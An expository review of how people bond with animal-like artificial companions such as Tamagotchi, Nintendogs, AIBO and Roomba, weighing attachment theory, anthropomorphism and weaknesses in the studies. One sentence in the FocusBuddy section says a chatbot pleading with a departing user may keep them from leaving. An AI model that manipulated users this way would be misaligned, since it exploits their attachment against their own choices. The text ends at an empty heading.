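# Animal and non-human characters in artificial companions and the attachment people form to them

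## What attachment, trust and disclosure mean when the companion is not human

An artificial companion is a program, toy or robot designed for an ongoing relationship with its user rather than for a task. Some companions are humanlike. Replika, a chatbot app, offers a conversation partner with a human face and a name, and a few robots are humanoid, or human-shaped. Others are animal-like (researchers also say "zoomorphic"), such as Sony's robot dog AIBO, or Paro, a robot baby seal that nursing homes give to residents with dementia. An animal-like companion does not have to copy a real species. The Tamagotchi, a Japanese keychain toy of the 1990s, featured a small imaginary creature.

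A companion's persona is the character it presents to its user, made up of its name, voice, story, behaviour and appearance. Suppose a company sold a companion in two versions that differed only in appearance, one a woman and the other a cat. Would users grow as attached to the cat as to the woman, rely on it as much and tell it the same secrets?

Attachment, trust and self-disclosure can easily occur without one another. Trust is willingness to rely on a companion's competence or apparent goodwill, and self-disclosure is telling it personal information. People dote on cats without wanting their advice, and they tell strangers on trains things they never tell their families. Moral standing, which means being owed consideration for one's own sake, is also separate from attachment. Someone might feel that kicking a robot dog wrongs the dog without feeling any bond with it.

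### Attachment and caregiving

"Attachment" ordinarily means roughly fondness, but it also has a narrower meaning that comes from the British psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth. *An Ethological Approach to Personality Development* (Ainsworth and Bowlby, 1991) traces the theory back to Bowlby's early work at a child guidance clinic in London. There he compared the histories of 44 young thieves with those of a matched group and found that long separations from the mother were more common among the thieves. Bowlby came to think that natural selection had given infants a behavioural system (crying, reaching and later following) that keeps a protective adult close.

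Ainsworth's 1988 lecture, *Attachments Beyond Infancy*, contains the definitions that matter most for artificial companions. An affectional bond is a lasting tie to a partner whom nobody else can replace. Someone with such a bond wants to stay close to the partner, enjoys reunion, suffers when separation is unexplained and grieves at permanent loss. An attachment is an affectional bond in which the person also gets, or at least seeks, security and comfort from the partner, and can go off and do other things with confidence because the partner is there.

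Later researchers usually boil this down to four markers, which *The Importance of the Secure Base Effect for Domestic Dogs* sets out compactly:

- proximity maintenance: staying near the attachment figure and resisting separation
- separation distress: becoming upset when separation happens anyway
- safe haven: going to the figure for contact and reassurance when upset
- secure base: exploring the surroundings without anxiety because the figure is at hand

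Ainsworth thought the secure base the most important of the four. She also devised the standard way to observe them, the strange situation test, which *Using machine learning to track dogs' exploratory behaviour* describes. A caregiver carries an infant into a room and puts it down. A stranger comes in, stays quiet for a while, talks to the caregiver and then approaches the infant with a toy. The caregiver leaves for up to three minutes, and when she returns, the stranger leaves. Once the infant is playing again, the caregiver leaves it alone for three minutes. The stranger then returns, followed by the caregiver. Infants typically explore and play more while the caregiver is in the room. An equivalent test for an artificial companion would be to take it away from its owner and watch what the owner does, which would test attachment much more fully than asking how fond of it the owner is.

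Parents also bond with their infants, but Ainsworth declined to call this attachment because a mother does not normally base her own security on her child. The parent's bond centres on the caregiving system, the motivation to protect and comfort someone who seems needy or distressed. Both bonds involve a wish for closeness and grief at loss, but they differ in who comforts whom. An observer therefore cannot tell from an owner's tears over a broken robot dog whether the owner has lost a source of comfort or a dependant.

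Psychologists have since extended the theory well beyond parents and children. Rabb, Law and colleagues review these extensions in *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, and pets are the easiest case. They cite Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, who argue that pet owners can show all four markers: they seek the animal's company, turn to it in times of need, take risks more confidently because of it and mourn its death. Zilcha-Mano's group also found a moderate correlation between how people relate to their pets and how they relate to other people, for instance anxiously or distantly.

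From the animal's side the picture is reversed. *Secure base effect in former shelter dogs and other family dogs* summarises two decades of research in which dogs appear to meet the same four criteria towards their owners, with the dog in the infant's position. This fits how owners feed, shelter and take their pets to the vet, and *A community case study of the human-animal bond in animal-assisted therapy* likens the bond to the one between caregiver and child for this reason. Most owners consider the animal family (85% of dog owners and 76% of cat owners in the United States, according to *Breast cancer treatment and recovery*), but as a junior member. Unlike a parent, a pet mostly receives care, even if it gives comfort back.

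Objects can also fill some of the role of an attachment figure. The paediatrician Donald Winnicott theorised that children use blankets and stuffed animals to cope with the discovery that caregivers are not always reliable. Rabb and colleagues describe experiments by Keefer and co-workers in which adults scored higher on a measure of attachment to objects after being prompted to think about the unreliability of people close to them. Like a blanket, a chatbot is always available, as long as the company that runs it stays in business.

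This broader use has made the word "attachment" ambiguous. Rabb and colleagues complain that research on computers and robots often uses it in the design theorist Donald Norman's sense, an accumulation of good experiences with a thing, and then discusses the results as if they showed the bond that Bowlby described. They propose a spectrum instead, on which a strong attachment shows all four markers to a high degree and a weak one shows only a few of them or faint traces of all four. The proposal is sensible, but it excludes bonds in which the human looks after the robot, which matters a great deal for robot animals. Rabb and colleagues justify the exclusion on the ground that a robot's neediness is usually a step towards some service to the human, whereas the relationship with a Tamagotchi consists entirely of looking after it.

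### When people see a mind in a machine

People presumably have to credit a companion with some sort of inner life before they can feel that it comforts or needs them. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of when people do this. The theory is still the usual starting point, and *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* recently applied it to human-looking AI characters.

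One factor in anthropomorphism is the knowledge that comes to mind. People know a lot about being human and use that knowledge to make sense of other things, especially things that look or act human. On this factor alone, people should anthropomorphize a companion presented as a cat less than one presented as a woman, but how much less is hard to say. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* summarizes Epley's view that eyes or a voice can be enough to make people think of a human. A cat has eyes, and a robot cat that speaks also has a voice. The animal shape may also lead people to draw on what they know about pets, so that they see the companion as playful or sulking but not as having opinions.

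Another factor is the need to predict. People who cannot work out what a thing will do next tend to explain its behaviour by what it wants. The companion's behaviour matters more here than its shape, and an animal form could make such explanations more or less likely. A robot cat that ignores its name and wanders off encourages people to talk about its moods. But people already know roughly what cats do, which makes the behaviour less puzzling.

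The remaining factor is the need for company. According to *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, people who want social connection look for it in their surroundings and, if necessary, invent it. Because this need lies in the user, the theory predicts that lonely people will see more of a mind in both the cat and the woman. The difference in how much mind they see in each might also shrink, if they are less particular about species, but the theory does not strictly require that.

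The theory explains anthropomorphism, which is neither attachment nor trust. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) argue that researchers have confused an even earlier step by using one word for both how human a robot looks and what people read into it. They define human-likeness as a property that designers build in, with animal-likeness as its counterpart for animals, and anthropomorphism as what goes on in the observer. In their example, a robot with eyes backs away when a person approaches, and one onlooker thinks it is frightened while another thinks it is being polite, though the design is the same. (Fur and a tail would probably make the polite reading rarer.) Phillips and de Visser think much of the effect of human-like design on people's responses likely comes through anthropomorphism, but they concede that existing studies make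 it hard to tell whether the design or the attribution causes those responses.

### Rival predictions about form

The case for a human persona is that people respond to a human form much as they respond to other humans. Phillips and de Visser cite many studies in which people rated more human-looking robots as more intelligent, likeable, credible and trustworthy. Prato-Previde, Basso Ricci and Colombo (2022), in *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond*, report a similar pattern with real animals. People prefer species that seem physically or mentally close to them, and perceived similarity brings out more attachment and caregiving. If this carries over to artificial companions, the woman will do better than the cat on every outcome, with the largest difference in how much people trust her advice.

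A human face also raises expectations. Someone who talks to an apparent woman expects her to follow the conversation, remember it and react like an adult, and judges her for each lapse. People don't expect this of a dog. Krueger, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Human–dog relationships as a working framework for exploring human–robot attachment*, argue for dog-like robots largely on this basis. They argue that relations between species are simpler than relations between people and so easier for engineers to imitate, and that a robot dog occupies its own niche instead of competing with humans. They also invoke the uncanny valley, a hypothesis by the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori. It holds that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the resemblance is almost perfect, when the small remaining faults cause unease and liking drops sharply.

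Krueger and colleagues offer a design framework, and most of their material concerns one product, AIBO. Their review therefore cannot show that people bond more readily with a robot dog than with a robot person. Experimenters have since made such comparisons directly.

The animal form may also encourage disclosure. People hold back embarrassing facts because they fear the listener's judgment, and a cat does not judge them. On this view, the user tells the cat more than the woman, even while trusting the cat's advice less. The opposing view is that people confide in order to be understood, and that a listener who cannot judge cannot understand either. Both views are somewhat plausible, and they may hold for different secrets. The first was easier to defend when robot animals could not speak. A cartoon cat that uses a large language model to answer in fluent English has plainly understood the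 confession, and whether people still feel unjudged by it needs to be tested.

Cuteness is a separate route to attachment. Adult dogs and cats keep infantile features, which in dogs include a shortened face and whining for attention. *Pet Face* discusses the hypothesis that such features both make pets attractive and motivate people to care for them. If so, people should feel protective of an artificial companion with the same features and distressed when someone mistreats it. They would not necessarily rely on it, since adults do not usually rely on babies. The prediction depends on infantile features rather than animal form, so it would apply to a humanoid with huge eyes and a small chin but not to a robot crocodile.

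### How researchers measure the outcomes

Many researchers measure attachment with questionnaires borrowed from the study of pets. The Lexington Attachment to Pets Scale asks owners how far they agree with 23 statements about what the animal means to them. Such scales mostly measure the strength of a bond and reveal much less about its kind. Someone who scores high may find a safe haven in the animal or may just enjoy fussing over it. *Exploring the connection between pet attachment and owner mental health* cites a systematic review of 40 studies on pet attachment and depression, of which only seven matched attachment theory as psychologists understand it.

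Closeness ratings are quicker. In the best known, participants choose which of seven pairs of circles, from barely touching to almost entirely overlapping, looks most like the relationship. Its wording isn't specific to people or pets, so it works well for comparing a woman character with a cat character, but it doesn't measure any of the four markers. A participant can pick a middling pair after ten minutes with a chatbot, long before a bond in Ainsworth's sense could have formed.

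Researchers measure disclosure by counting words or timing how long people talk, by having raters judge how intimate the content is, or by asking participants how much they revealed. These measures can disagree, because someone can write two hundred words about the weather without disclosing anything personal. A companion that asks follow-up questions will also collect more words than one that purrs, regardless of how users feel about the companion.

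Trust scales also have problems. Phillips and de Visser's collection of instruments includes a ten-item measure of responses to AI agents, with separate parts for connection, helpfulness, trust, empathy and satisfaction. They note that some of these parts overlap with the supposed consequences of anthropomorphism. A single trust score can also combine competence with goodwill, and a robot kitten might well score badly on one and very well on the other. Testing whether people act on a companion's recommendation is more informative, but it only works if the companion can recommend something.

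The Godspeed questionnaires are commonly used to rate robots. Their anthropomorphism scale mixes items about human-like appearance with items about the human qualities people attribute to a robot. A robot cat will lose points for not looking human, even if its owner is certain that it has feelings. If a study uses this scale to compare animal and human forms, the human forms will tend to score higher partly because they look human.

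### What changes along with the form

The experiment with the woman and the cat is difficult to find among real products, because they differ in more than whether the character is human. Robot animals usually have bodies, often with fur, that people stroke, while human-like companions are mostly voices or text on a screen that people talk to. A robot dog is there to play, whereas a humanoid may be there to give information. Comparing their users therefore also means comparing speech, touch, task and the kinds of people who buy each product.

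Studies of robots alone have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Phillips and de Visser, some researchers choose a handful of robots, label them "mechanical" or "humanoid" and compare reactions to them, although robots with the same label differ widely in the number and detail of their human features. Others vary a single feature, such as the face, and learn little about the others.

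Speech can make a large difference to how attached people feel to a robot. *Dobby* (2023) reports a trial comparing a tour-guide robot that conversed using OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 with a version that did not converse. Participants rated the talking version much higher on personality and on their emotional attachment to it. So when a talking humanoid outscores a silent robot seal, the difference may have nothing to do with shape. The talking Dobby was also sarcastic and made jokes, which people laughed at, so speech alone may not explain its higher ratings. The attachment visitors report at the end of a tour is also closer to Norman's sense of the word than to Bowlby's.

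Experimenters can get around some of this. On a screen, they can keep the software fixed and change only the picture and the name. They then need a manipulation check, a measurement of whether participants noticed the difference, because a small cat icon in the corner of a chat window is easy to overlook. With robots, they can use an active control, a comparison condition that shares everything with the treatment except the feature under test. Comparing a robot animal with a plush toy that looks like it shows what the machinery adds, but doesn't test the effect of the animal form, since both have it. Testing that would require putting a different skin on the same machine. Krueger and colleagues mention a project that partly did this by adding a tail and a bark to a Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner. The project also gave the robot dog-like behaviour, so the shape was not the only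 thing that changed.

### Robot vacuum cleaners

Nobody gave the plain Roomba the character of a person or an animal. It is low and round so that it fits under furniture, and it beeps. In *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) sought out owners who loved theirs. They read 760 messages on an owners' forum, found some expression of intimacy in 188 of them, and interviewed 30 enthusiasts, 18 by telephone and 12 by email.

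Twenty-one of the 30 had named the robot. Sixteen spoke of it as having a gender, 18 felt that it had intentions, feelings or unique characteristics, and three listed it, with name and age, when the researchers asked who lived in the household. The owners worried about the robot when it got stuck and went to rescue it. One family was uneasy about a factory exchange because "Spot" would be replaced by a different machine. This nearly meets Ainsworth's test of an affectional bond, that no other partner can take the first one's place. Much as the need-to-predict factor would suggest, most owners read personality into the robot's wandering, which comes from a partly random algorithm for covering the whole floor. One man who owned three cleaning robots considered each a distinct character, although he knew they ran nearly the same firmware.

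Sung and colleagues conclude that a human or animal form may not be necessary for strong responses. One participant's wife refused to have an AIBO in the house because it was a "fake dog", and was more comfortable with machines that did not look alive. But the bond in these interviews is mostly one of caregiving. Owners protected the robot, cleaned its brushes and felt sorry for it. They hardly ever described going to it for comfort after a bad day, which would mark it as a safe haven.

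The researchers had also picked these people for their enthusiasm. A year later, Sung, Grinter and colleagues surveyed 379 Roomba owners for *Housewives or Technophiles?*, recruiting over 90% of them through a notice on the classifieds site Craigslist, and found much lower figures. Only 87 (23%) had named the robot, compared with 70% of the enthusiasts. Forty-four ascribed a personality to it and 42 talked to it, while 276 watched it run for fun.

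Only 18 of the 42 people who talked to their Roomba saw a personality in it, so talking to a machine is poor evidence that someone believes it has a mind. Pet owners were more likely than others to see a personality (33 of 188, compared with 11 of 185), and some of them may have carried over habits they had learned with their pets. Owners who named the robot were also more satisfied with it (4.99 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.57 for the rest), but a survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether naming it made them like it more or they named it because they already liked it.

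## Tamagotchi and Nintendogs: attachment to pets on a screen

The Japanese toymaker Bandai launched the Tamagotchi in November 1996. Its only function is to be looked after, unlike the Roomba, which owners bought to clean the floor and ended up looking after. The toy is a plastic egg about five centimetres tall on a keychain, with three buttons and a 32-by-16-pixel black-and-white screen. The creature on the screen cannot speak and does not look much like any real animal. Bandai's manual introduced it as an alien that had come to learn about life on Earth.

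Jiji Press (2026) reports in *Japan's "Tamagotchi" Digital Pet Toy Marks 30th Anniversary* that the toy caught on with Japanese high school girls and then with nearly everyone. When the craze ended, Bandai had huge unsold stock, took a special loss of 6 billion yen and stopped selling the toy. It relaunched the Tamagotchi in 2004 for younger girls, and sales had passed 100 million by the summer of 2025. That year's model lets owners connect their devices and play together. Bandai has also released a replica of the 1996 original, and the Tamagotchi website (2023) has instructions for the same routine of feeding, cleaning and scolding.

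### The care loop

Manuals.plus' *Tamagotchi Instructions* reproduces the manual of 1996–97, and the fan-run Tamagotchi Wiki adds the timings. A Tamagotchi's life goes like this:

1. The owner sets the clock, and an egg hatches five minutes later.
2. Two meters of four hearts each, one for hunger and one for happiness, run down with time. The owner sees them only by opening a status screen.
3. When a meter is empty, the toy beeps and an attention icon lights up.
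4. The owner feeds the creature a meal to refill the hunger meter, or plays a guessing game with it to refill the happiness meter. A snack also raises happiness, but too many snacks make the creature ill.
5. If the owner does nothing for 15 minutes, the icon goes out and the program counts a care mistake.
6. The creature becomes a child after 65 minutes, a teenager at about three days and an adult at about six. The quality of care determines which of two teenagers and six ordinary adults it turns into.
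7. Severe neglect kills it early. Good care only postpones death from old age.

A Tamagotchi does not beep when its creature soils the screen or falls ill, so a careful owner has to keep checking. It also sometimes beeps when the creature is neither hungry nor unhappy, and the owner is then supposed to scold it. These false alarms are programmed, but to the owner they look like naughtiness.

The original Tamagotchi needs the most attention near the end of its life, when its hunger meter can lose a heart every six minutes and go from full to empty in 24. Japanese models mark the death with a ghost beside a gravestone, and the first English-language version shows an angel among stars. The manual describes death only as the creature's return to its home planet. Its grades for owners depend on the creature's age in days, from "Try harder next time" for five or fewer to "Amazing" for 23 or more.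 After a death, pressing two buttons together produces a new egg.

### Donath on simple behaviour and the off switch

Judith Donath of the MIT Media Lab thinks this behaviour, rather than the creature's looks, explains why people became so attached. Her encyclopedia entry *Artificial Pets* identifies four features that the Tamagotchi shares with much more elaborate pets such as AIBO. An artificial pet appears to have goals of its own, most convincingly when it does not do what the owner wants. The Tamagotchi's false alarms are a very simple way to create this impression. The pet depends on the owner, who therefore feels responsible. It needs frequent interaction, and an owner who has spent hours on it wants it to do well. It also develops according to how it is treated, which gives the owner something to be proud of.

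Donath adds that thinking of the toy as a pet changes what counts as reasonable behaviour. Leaving a dinner to play a game seems obsessive, but leaving to help a pet in need seems responsible. Calling something a pet isn't enough, though, as pets on computer screens were far less popular than key-chain pets. Donath's explanation is that the key-chain pet was a physical object, which made it easier to accept as a creature, and that owners could switch a screen pet off, which removed the urgency and broke the illusion that it was alive.

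If a virtual pet stops running when its owner turns it off, nothing happens to it during the school day. But a Tamagotchi keeps getting hungry in a schoolbag, so caring for it competes with everything else its owner does. The first pets could die after half a day without care, according to the magazine Tokyo Weekender. One owner told Smithsonian Magazine, for *Keeping Tamagotchi Alive*, that her mother had tended the pets during school and tennis lessons. Many schools banned the toy, and the German broadcaster DW reports that it kept children up at night.

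Owners could, however, mute the sound or pause the creature by leaving the clock in setting mode, where it neither aged nor went hungry. The manual explains the mute but not the pause, so some of the urgency probably depended on owners not knowing they could pause it.

Donath's comparison is suggestive, but popularity isn't the same as attachment, and key-chain pets were also cheap, portable and fashionable. Later sales also complicate her argument. Players can switch off Nintendogs, a puppy game Nintendo released for a handheld console in 2005, and the puppy never dies. Yet Lawson and Chesney, in *The Impact of Owner Age on Companionship with Virtual Pets*, put its sales at over 7 million, compared with about 2 million for Petz, a series of computer pets that had been on sale for almost a decade longer. Portability and realistic graphics may have mattered more than the off switch. Researchers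 also disagree about whether the Tamagotchi has a body. Donath counts the whole plastic egg as the pet, whereas Dodd, Fowler and Lottridge (2025), in *Purr-ogrammed love*, a review of 45 works on virtual pets, treat the egg as a portable cage with the pet inside.

### Grief and boredom

Most of the evidence that people became attached to Tamagotchis consists of stories about the pets' deaths. Owners set up online cemeteries, and Lawson and Chesney mention that a few pets were buried in real ones. The owner who spoke to Smithsonian Magazine remembered that the news of a pet's death was traumatic for her sister. Dodd and colleagues cite an observation that some children bullied others by overfeeding the victims' pets until the pets died, which would only work if the victims cared about them. They also repeat a claim that the toy directly caused nervous breakdowns and human deaths. That claim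 deserves little weight without a documented case, and Tokyo Weekender reports that people now consider the old rumours of teenage suicides baseless.

The mourners were presumably a small and unusual minority of the people who bought some 40 million of the early toys. But their grief shows that need, timing and loss can create a bond in some people even when the toy barely resembles an animal and cannot speak. As with the Roomba, the bond looks like caregiving. Owners had to keep the toy close or it would die, and the stories don't describe people going to it for comfort.

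The bond could also end without grief. Dodd and colleagues point out that owners grieve only if the pet dies while it still interests them. Once they are bored, they may not notice its death. An affectional bond in Ainsworth's sense is supposed to last longer than that.

### Does nurturing make people care?

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, argues that people come to love what they nurture. On her account, children came to care about digital pets by feeding them and meeting their other demands, without first deciding that the pets deserved care.

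Turkle found something similar among old people. In *Love's Labor Lost*, she describes leaving four My Real Babies, robotic baby dolls, in a nursing home over a summer. When she came back in the fall there were seven, because the nursing staff had bought more on eBay to meet demand. Turkle thinks the doll made residents feel wanted. They had few things left that they could reliably take care of, and some feared failing with a real pet. The doll is modelled on a human, so if she is right, attachment depends on a companion seeming to need someone, whatever its species. But the staff also took the doll's demands seriously, and the residents may have been responding partly to the staff.

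Observations like these cannot establish whether care or attachment came first, since people who already like a toy will look after it more. In *Caregiving role in human-robot interaction*, Kim, Park and Sundar (2013) ran an experiment in which sixty college students met a robot called Nao. For some students the robot played an eye doctor and the student played the patient, and for the others the roles were reversed. According to Penn State's account of the results, the robot seemed to have more social presence, meaning that it came across more like a real person, when it gave care. This does not favour Turkle's view. Students who saw more benefit in the robot were also more satisfied with the relationship and trusted the robot more.

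But examining a robot's eyes once is very different from keeping a creature alive for two weeks. Nao didn't depend on the students, grow under their care or risk dying, and trust and social presence are not the same as attachment. A closer test would give two groups the same screen pet, make it need care from only one group, and then take it away from both.

Children do not always nurture their virtual pets as much as they say. In fieldwork that Dodd and colleagues cite, children told their teachers that they enjoyed the caring and the responsibility, but they spent their time on the mini-games.

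### Teaching care or wasting it

Donath describes a dispute over how these toys affect children. Defenders say that children can safely practise responsibility on them. Critics say that the toys waste empathy that should go to real beings, or that they erode responsibility, because a child can neglect the pet until it dies and face no moral consequences. These two criticisms are hard to reconcile, because the first depends on children feeling a lot of empathy for the pet, while the second is that they will learn not to mind neglecting it.

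People who complain about waste also assume that a toy is the wrong sort of thing to be a pet. *Beyond Pets* (Wrye, 2009) uses virtual pets to argue that nothing is a pet by nature, and that people make something a pet by how they treat it. This is plausible, but a Tamagotchi could be a pet in Wrye's sense and still have no moral standing, so the argument doesn't settle whether anyone can wrong one.

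The defenders have a little evidence. In Simon Fraser University's *The Socio-emotional Effects of a Computer-simulated Animal on Children's Empathy*, David Kaufman and Lily Tsai had 51 children aged 9 to 11 play Nintendogs for three weeks. The children's average scores for empathy and humane attitudes rose, and scores were related to how long they had played. Dodd and colleagues add that empathy improved only among children who had not previously interacted with real pets. If so, the game may teach these children something that others have already learned from animals. But the scores came from questionnaires given before and after, and could also have risen because the children had spent three weeks paying attention to the subject or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Nintendogs cannot die, so the study did not test whether letting a pet die makes children careless.

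### Nintendogs compared with real pets

A Nintendogs player feeds, waters, walks and trains an animated puppy and strokes it through a touch screen. In 2007 Thomas Chesney and Shaun Lawson published a survey comparing the puppy with living animals. They emailed 605 Nintendogs users and received 80 replies (13%). They also sent 900 requests to a similar group, asking people about their real pet if they had one, and received 116 replies. The virtual dog provided companionship, but significantly less than a real dog or cat.

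They measured companionship with the Comfort from Companion Animals Scale. Owners rate 11 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), so totals range from 11 to 44. Some statements are about feeling loved and others about feeling needed, so, as with other pet questionnaires, readers can tell little about the kind of bond from a high total. *Human-animal relationships and interactions during the Covid-19 lockdown phase in the UK* used the same scale and treats it as a measure of closeness and comfort, not of all aspects of attachment.

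Nearly nine in ten of the Nintendogs users did not reply to the email. Those who did were probably fonder of the game than those who didn't, so the survey likely overstates how much companionship the average player gets from it. Enthusiasts may also have been overrepresented among the pet owners, but it is hard to judge by how much because an unknown number of the 900 had no pet. My guess is that this bias is worse for the game, since owners need less enthusiasm to call a living dog a companion. If so, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

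Nintendogs owners reported this companionship even though their puppy cannot die, so it evidently doesn't require the threat of loss. Children also don't always feel more attached to a pet that needs care. Dodd and colleagues describe a study in which children aged 4 to 6 decided whether phrases fitted a soft toy pug, which never has to be fed, a Nintendogs pug or both. The children tended to choose the toy, especially for phrases about loving connections.

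Lawson and Chesney then asked whether younger owners get more from virtual pets than older ones. They used 83 replies from Nintendogs owners (three more than in the first survey, from the same number of emails) and added 40 from AIBO owners. Owners aged 16 or under averaged 34.6 on the scale and older owners averaged 30.0, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The gap persisted at every age cutoff they tried between 16 and 22, but this adds little evidence because each cutoff regroups the same 123 people.

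Age was also confounded with product. The Nintendogs owners were 17 on average and the AIBO owners 34, so the comparison is partly between a £30 game and a £1,400 robot. Lawson and Chesney mention limited further data in which the two products did not differ after they accounted for age. That would support an effect of age, but they give no figures.

### Pets that depend on their owner's self-care

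Some designers have since linked a pet's condition to its owner's physical activity. Dodd and colleagues describe a virtual dog that became fitter and learned tricks faster when children exercised, and virtual fish whose appearance changed with their owners' step counts. The dog motivated children to exercise more, but participation in the fish project declined over time. Newer pets serve other purposes. *Exploring a Virtual Pet to Provide Context Notifications* (2026) proposes using one to deliver a tourism app's alerts, on the theory that people find an interruption less intrusive when it comes from a creature they are fond of. In Pengu, an app discussed in an opinion piece in TheBlaze, friends raise a virtual pet together.

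*FocusBuddy* (Ouf and Hussein, 2026) describes the closest recent relative of the Tamagotchi, a fabric sleeve for a water bottle with a motion sensor and a cat made of 25 small lights. The cat gets hungry 30 minutes after its owner's last drink and bored after an hour without movement. Ignoring prompts loses points, and the cat dies when none are left. Twenty undergraduates used the sleeve for two weeks. Their median water intake while working rose from three cups a day to four, and their longest stretch of sitting fell from 162.5 minutes to 90.

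These figures are weak evidence that the cat changed anyone's habits. The students estimated their old and new habits in the same interview at the end, and there was no control group, so ordinary reminders might have worked just as well. Their comments about the cat are more informative, such as one student's remark that "I was helping it by helping myself". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that a companion is especially hard to leave when it both comforts its user and seems to need them, which is also why pleading with a departing user may work for a chatbot.

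Other students felt guilty. One took breaks mostly out of guilt about the cat, and another avoided looking at it on stressful days because its sadness felt like a reprimand. Reactions varied a lot, and average agreement with "I felt bad when the pet's condition got worse" was only 2.8 out of 5. The guilt came from seeing the cat get worse while they were busy. A lifelike face can't explain it, since four participants had trouble reading the display at all. One participant noticed that the cat visibly declined more after a missed prompt than it recovered after a completed one. Ouf and Hussein call this a design error and recommend a pet that recovers quickly after lapses. Three participants wanted the option to separate the reminders from the cat's mood or switch to neutral feedback. This would remove the guilt, but probably also much of the reason to care about the cat.

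## AIBO: what owners and children believed about a robot dog

In 1999 Sony put 3,000 AIBO robot dogs on sale in Japan, and they sold out in 17 seconds. AIBO cost well over $1,000 and, like the Tamagotchi, did no useful work. *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* (Donath, 2018) explains that AIBO's lead inventor, the AI researcher Masahiro Fujita, suggested a pet partly because Sony could build one. A robot pet does not need to hold a conversation or do difficult physical jobs, and nothing critical depends on it. Krueger and colleagues later made a similar case for dog-like robots in general.

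AIBO had to stay interesting for a long time, so Fujita's team gave it internal "emotional states" based on biologists' models of what motivates animals. These states and the input from its sensors together triggered its actions. If someone held out a hand, AIBO would probably offer a paw, but it might hesitate or ignore the hand, depending on recent events and what it had learned. The designers wanted behaviour that owners could neither fully predict nor dismiss as random. They also varied the timing, so AIBO reacted at once to a loud noise but paused before responding to some other things, as if it were thinking. Owners could reinforce behaviour they liked, so each robot gradually became different from the rest.

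Later AIBO models could express more. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, the $1,599 ERS-7 came with six emotions: happiness, anger, fear, sadness, surprise and discontent. A pat on the head could make it happy enough to do tricks. A smack on the nose made it look hurt, and it learned not to repeat what it had just done.

AIBO had a rounded, puppy-like body, flapping ears and a wagging tail, but it was plainly a machine. Donath writes that the designers chose the mechanical look partly to avoid the uncanny valley and partly to lower expectations. People expect little of something that looks like a machine, so a hesitation or a wag of the tail impresses them more. On a robot with convincing fur, the same movements might look like a clumsy imitation of a dog. This explanation is plausible, but AIBO's popularity can't confirm it. Testing it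 would require an otherwise identical AIBO with fur.

### What owners wrote online

Much of what researchers know about AIBO's early owners comes from what the owners told one another online. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 postings and recorded which of several ideas about AIBO people expressed. The postings came from three online forums, according to a University of Washington release. Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009), in *Robotic Pets in Human Lives*, put the number of owners at 182, all adults. The figure for moral standing comes from a later summary by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*.

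| Idea expressed | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technological essence | AIBO is a piece of technology | 75% |
| Life-like essence | AIBO is in some way like a living thing | 49% |
| Mental states | AIBO has intentions, feelings or other states of mind | 60% |
| Social rapport | AIBO is a companion, friend or family member | 59% |
| Moral standing | AIBO has rights, merits respect or care, or can deserve blame | 12% |

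An earlier short report by Kahn, Friedman and Hagman used broader labels and gave slightly different figures: essences (79%), agency (60%) and social standing (59%). The two kinds of essence in the table add up to 124%, so at least 24% of participants must have written about AIBO both as a machine and as something lifelike. If the earlier 79% covers everyone who mentioned either kind, about 45% did.

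The 12% is harder to interpret. The postings were spontaneous, and an owner who wrote only to ask for help with a battery had not denied that AIBO had rights. Kahn and colleagues also describe the 12% as a share of postings, while the other figures are shares of participants. Unless that is loose wording, the share of owners who ever said AIBO had rights could be higher. People who post about a robot dog are also probably fonder of it than the average buyer, as with the Roomba enthusiasts.

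In *Anthropomorphic Language in Online Forums about Roomba, AIBO and the iPad*, Fink, Mubin and colleagues (2012) analysed 750 postings to see how often people referred to each device as if it were alive. In their early results, 56% of the language in the AIBO forum was anthropomorphic, compared with 11% in the Roomba forum and 2% in the iPad forum. The dog shape may account for some of that gap, but AIBO also had programmed moods and learned from its owner, and Sony sold it as a pet, which probably encouraged people to call it "he".

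### Family members without rights

One owner in the forum study wrote of loving a robot named Spaz, telling him so all the time, and considering him part of the family. The owner added that "he always makes me feel better when things aren't so great". This describes a safe haven, which Roomba and Tamagotchi owners hardly ever mentioned, but it is only one posting, and its writer was unsure how strong the attachment was. The Los Angeles Times (2001) found other owners who considered their AIBOs family, and described a huge, scowling potter who became sentimental in a roomful of them.

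Someone can think of AIBO as a family member without believing that anyone could wrong it, just as people can grieve over selling a childhood home without thinking the sale was unfair to the house. "Family member" describes AIBO's place in the household and how its owner feels about it. Whether mistreating AIBO wrongs it depends on whether things can go well or badly for AIBO itself.

Genie Boutchia, an owner in Massachusetts, told the Christian Science Monitor that she felt guilty when she played with her two newer robot dogs and left out the older one, Lila. When a buyer offered $850 for Lila, Boutchia felt even guiltier and decided not to sell. Yet she said she knew intellectually that the robots had no feelings. Her guilt seems to have come from having looked after Lila rather than from believing that Lila minded.

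This doesn't explain the 60% who attributed mental states to AIBO. If AIBO really gets sad, neglecting it ought to matter. Perhaps owners talked about its moods the way chess players talk about what a program "wants", because that is the easiest way to describe what the machine will do next. They may also have been playing along with a fiction they could drop when it became inconvenient. Donath notes that many owners liked being able to switch AIBO off when they went on holiday.

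Donath also asks why anyone would play fetch with a robot. People throw balls for dogs because dogs enjoy it, and they rarely play fetch with each other. If AIBO enjoys nothing, the game seems pointless. Yet some owners reported playing with AIBO for about an hour on a typical day. Donath probably underrates the other pleasures of the game, such as teaching a machine a trick or seeing what it will do. Most of the Roomba owners in Sung and colleagues' survey watched their robot run for fun, presumably not for the robot's sake.

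### Preschoolers with AIBO and a plush dog

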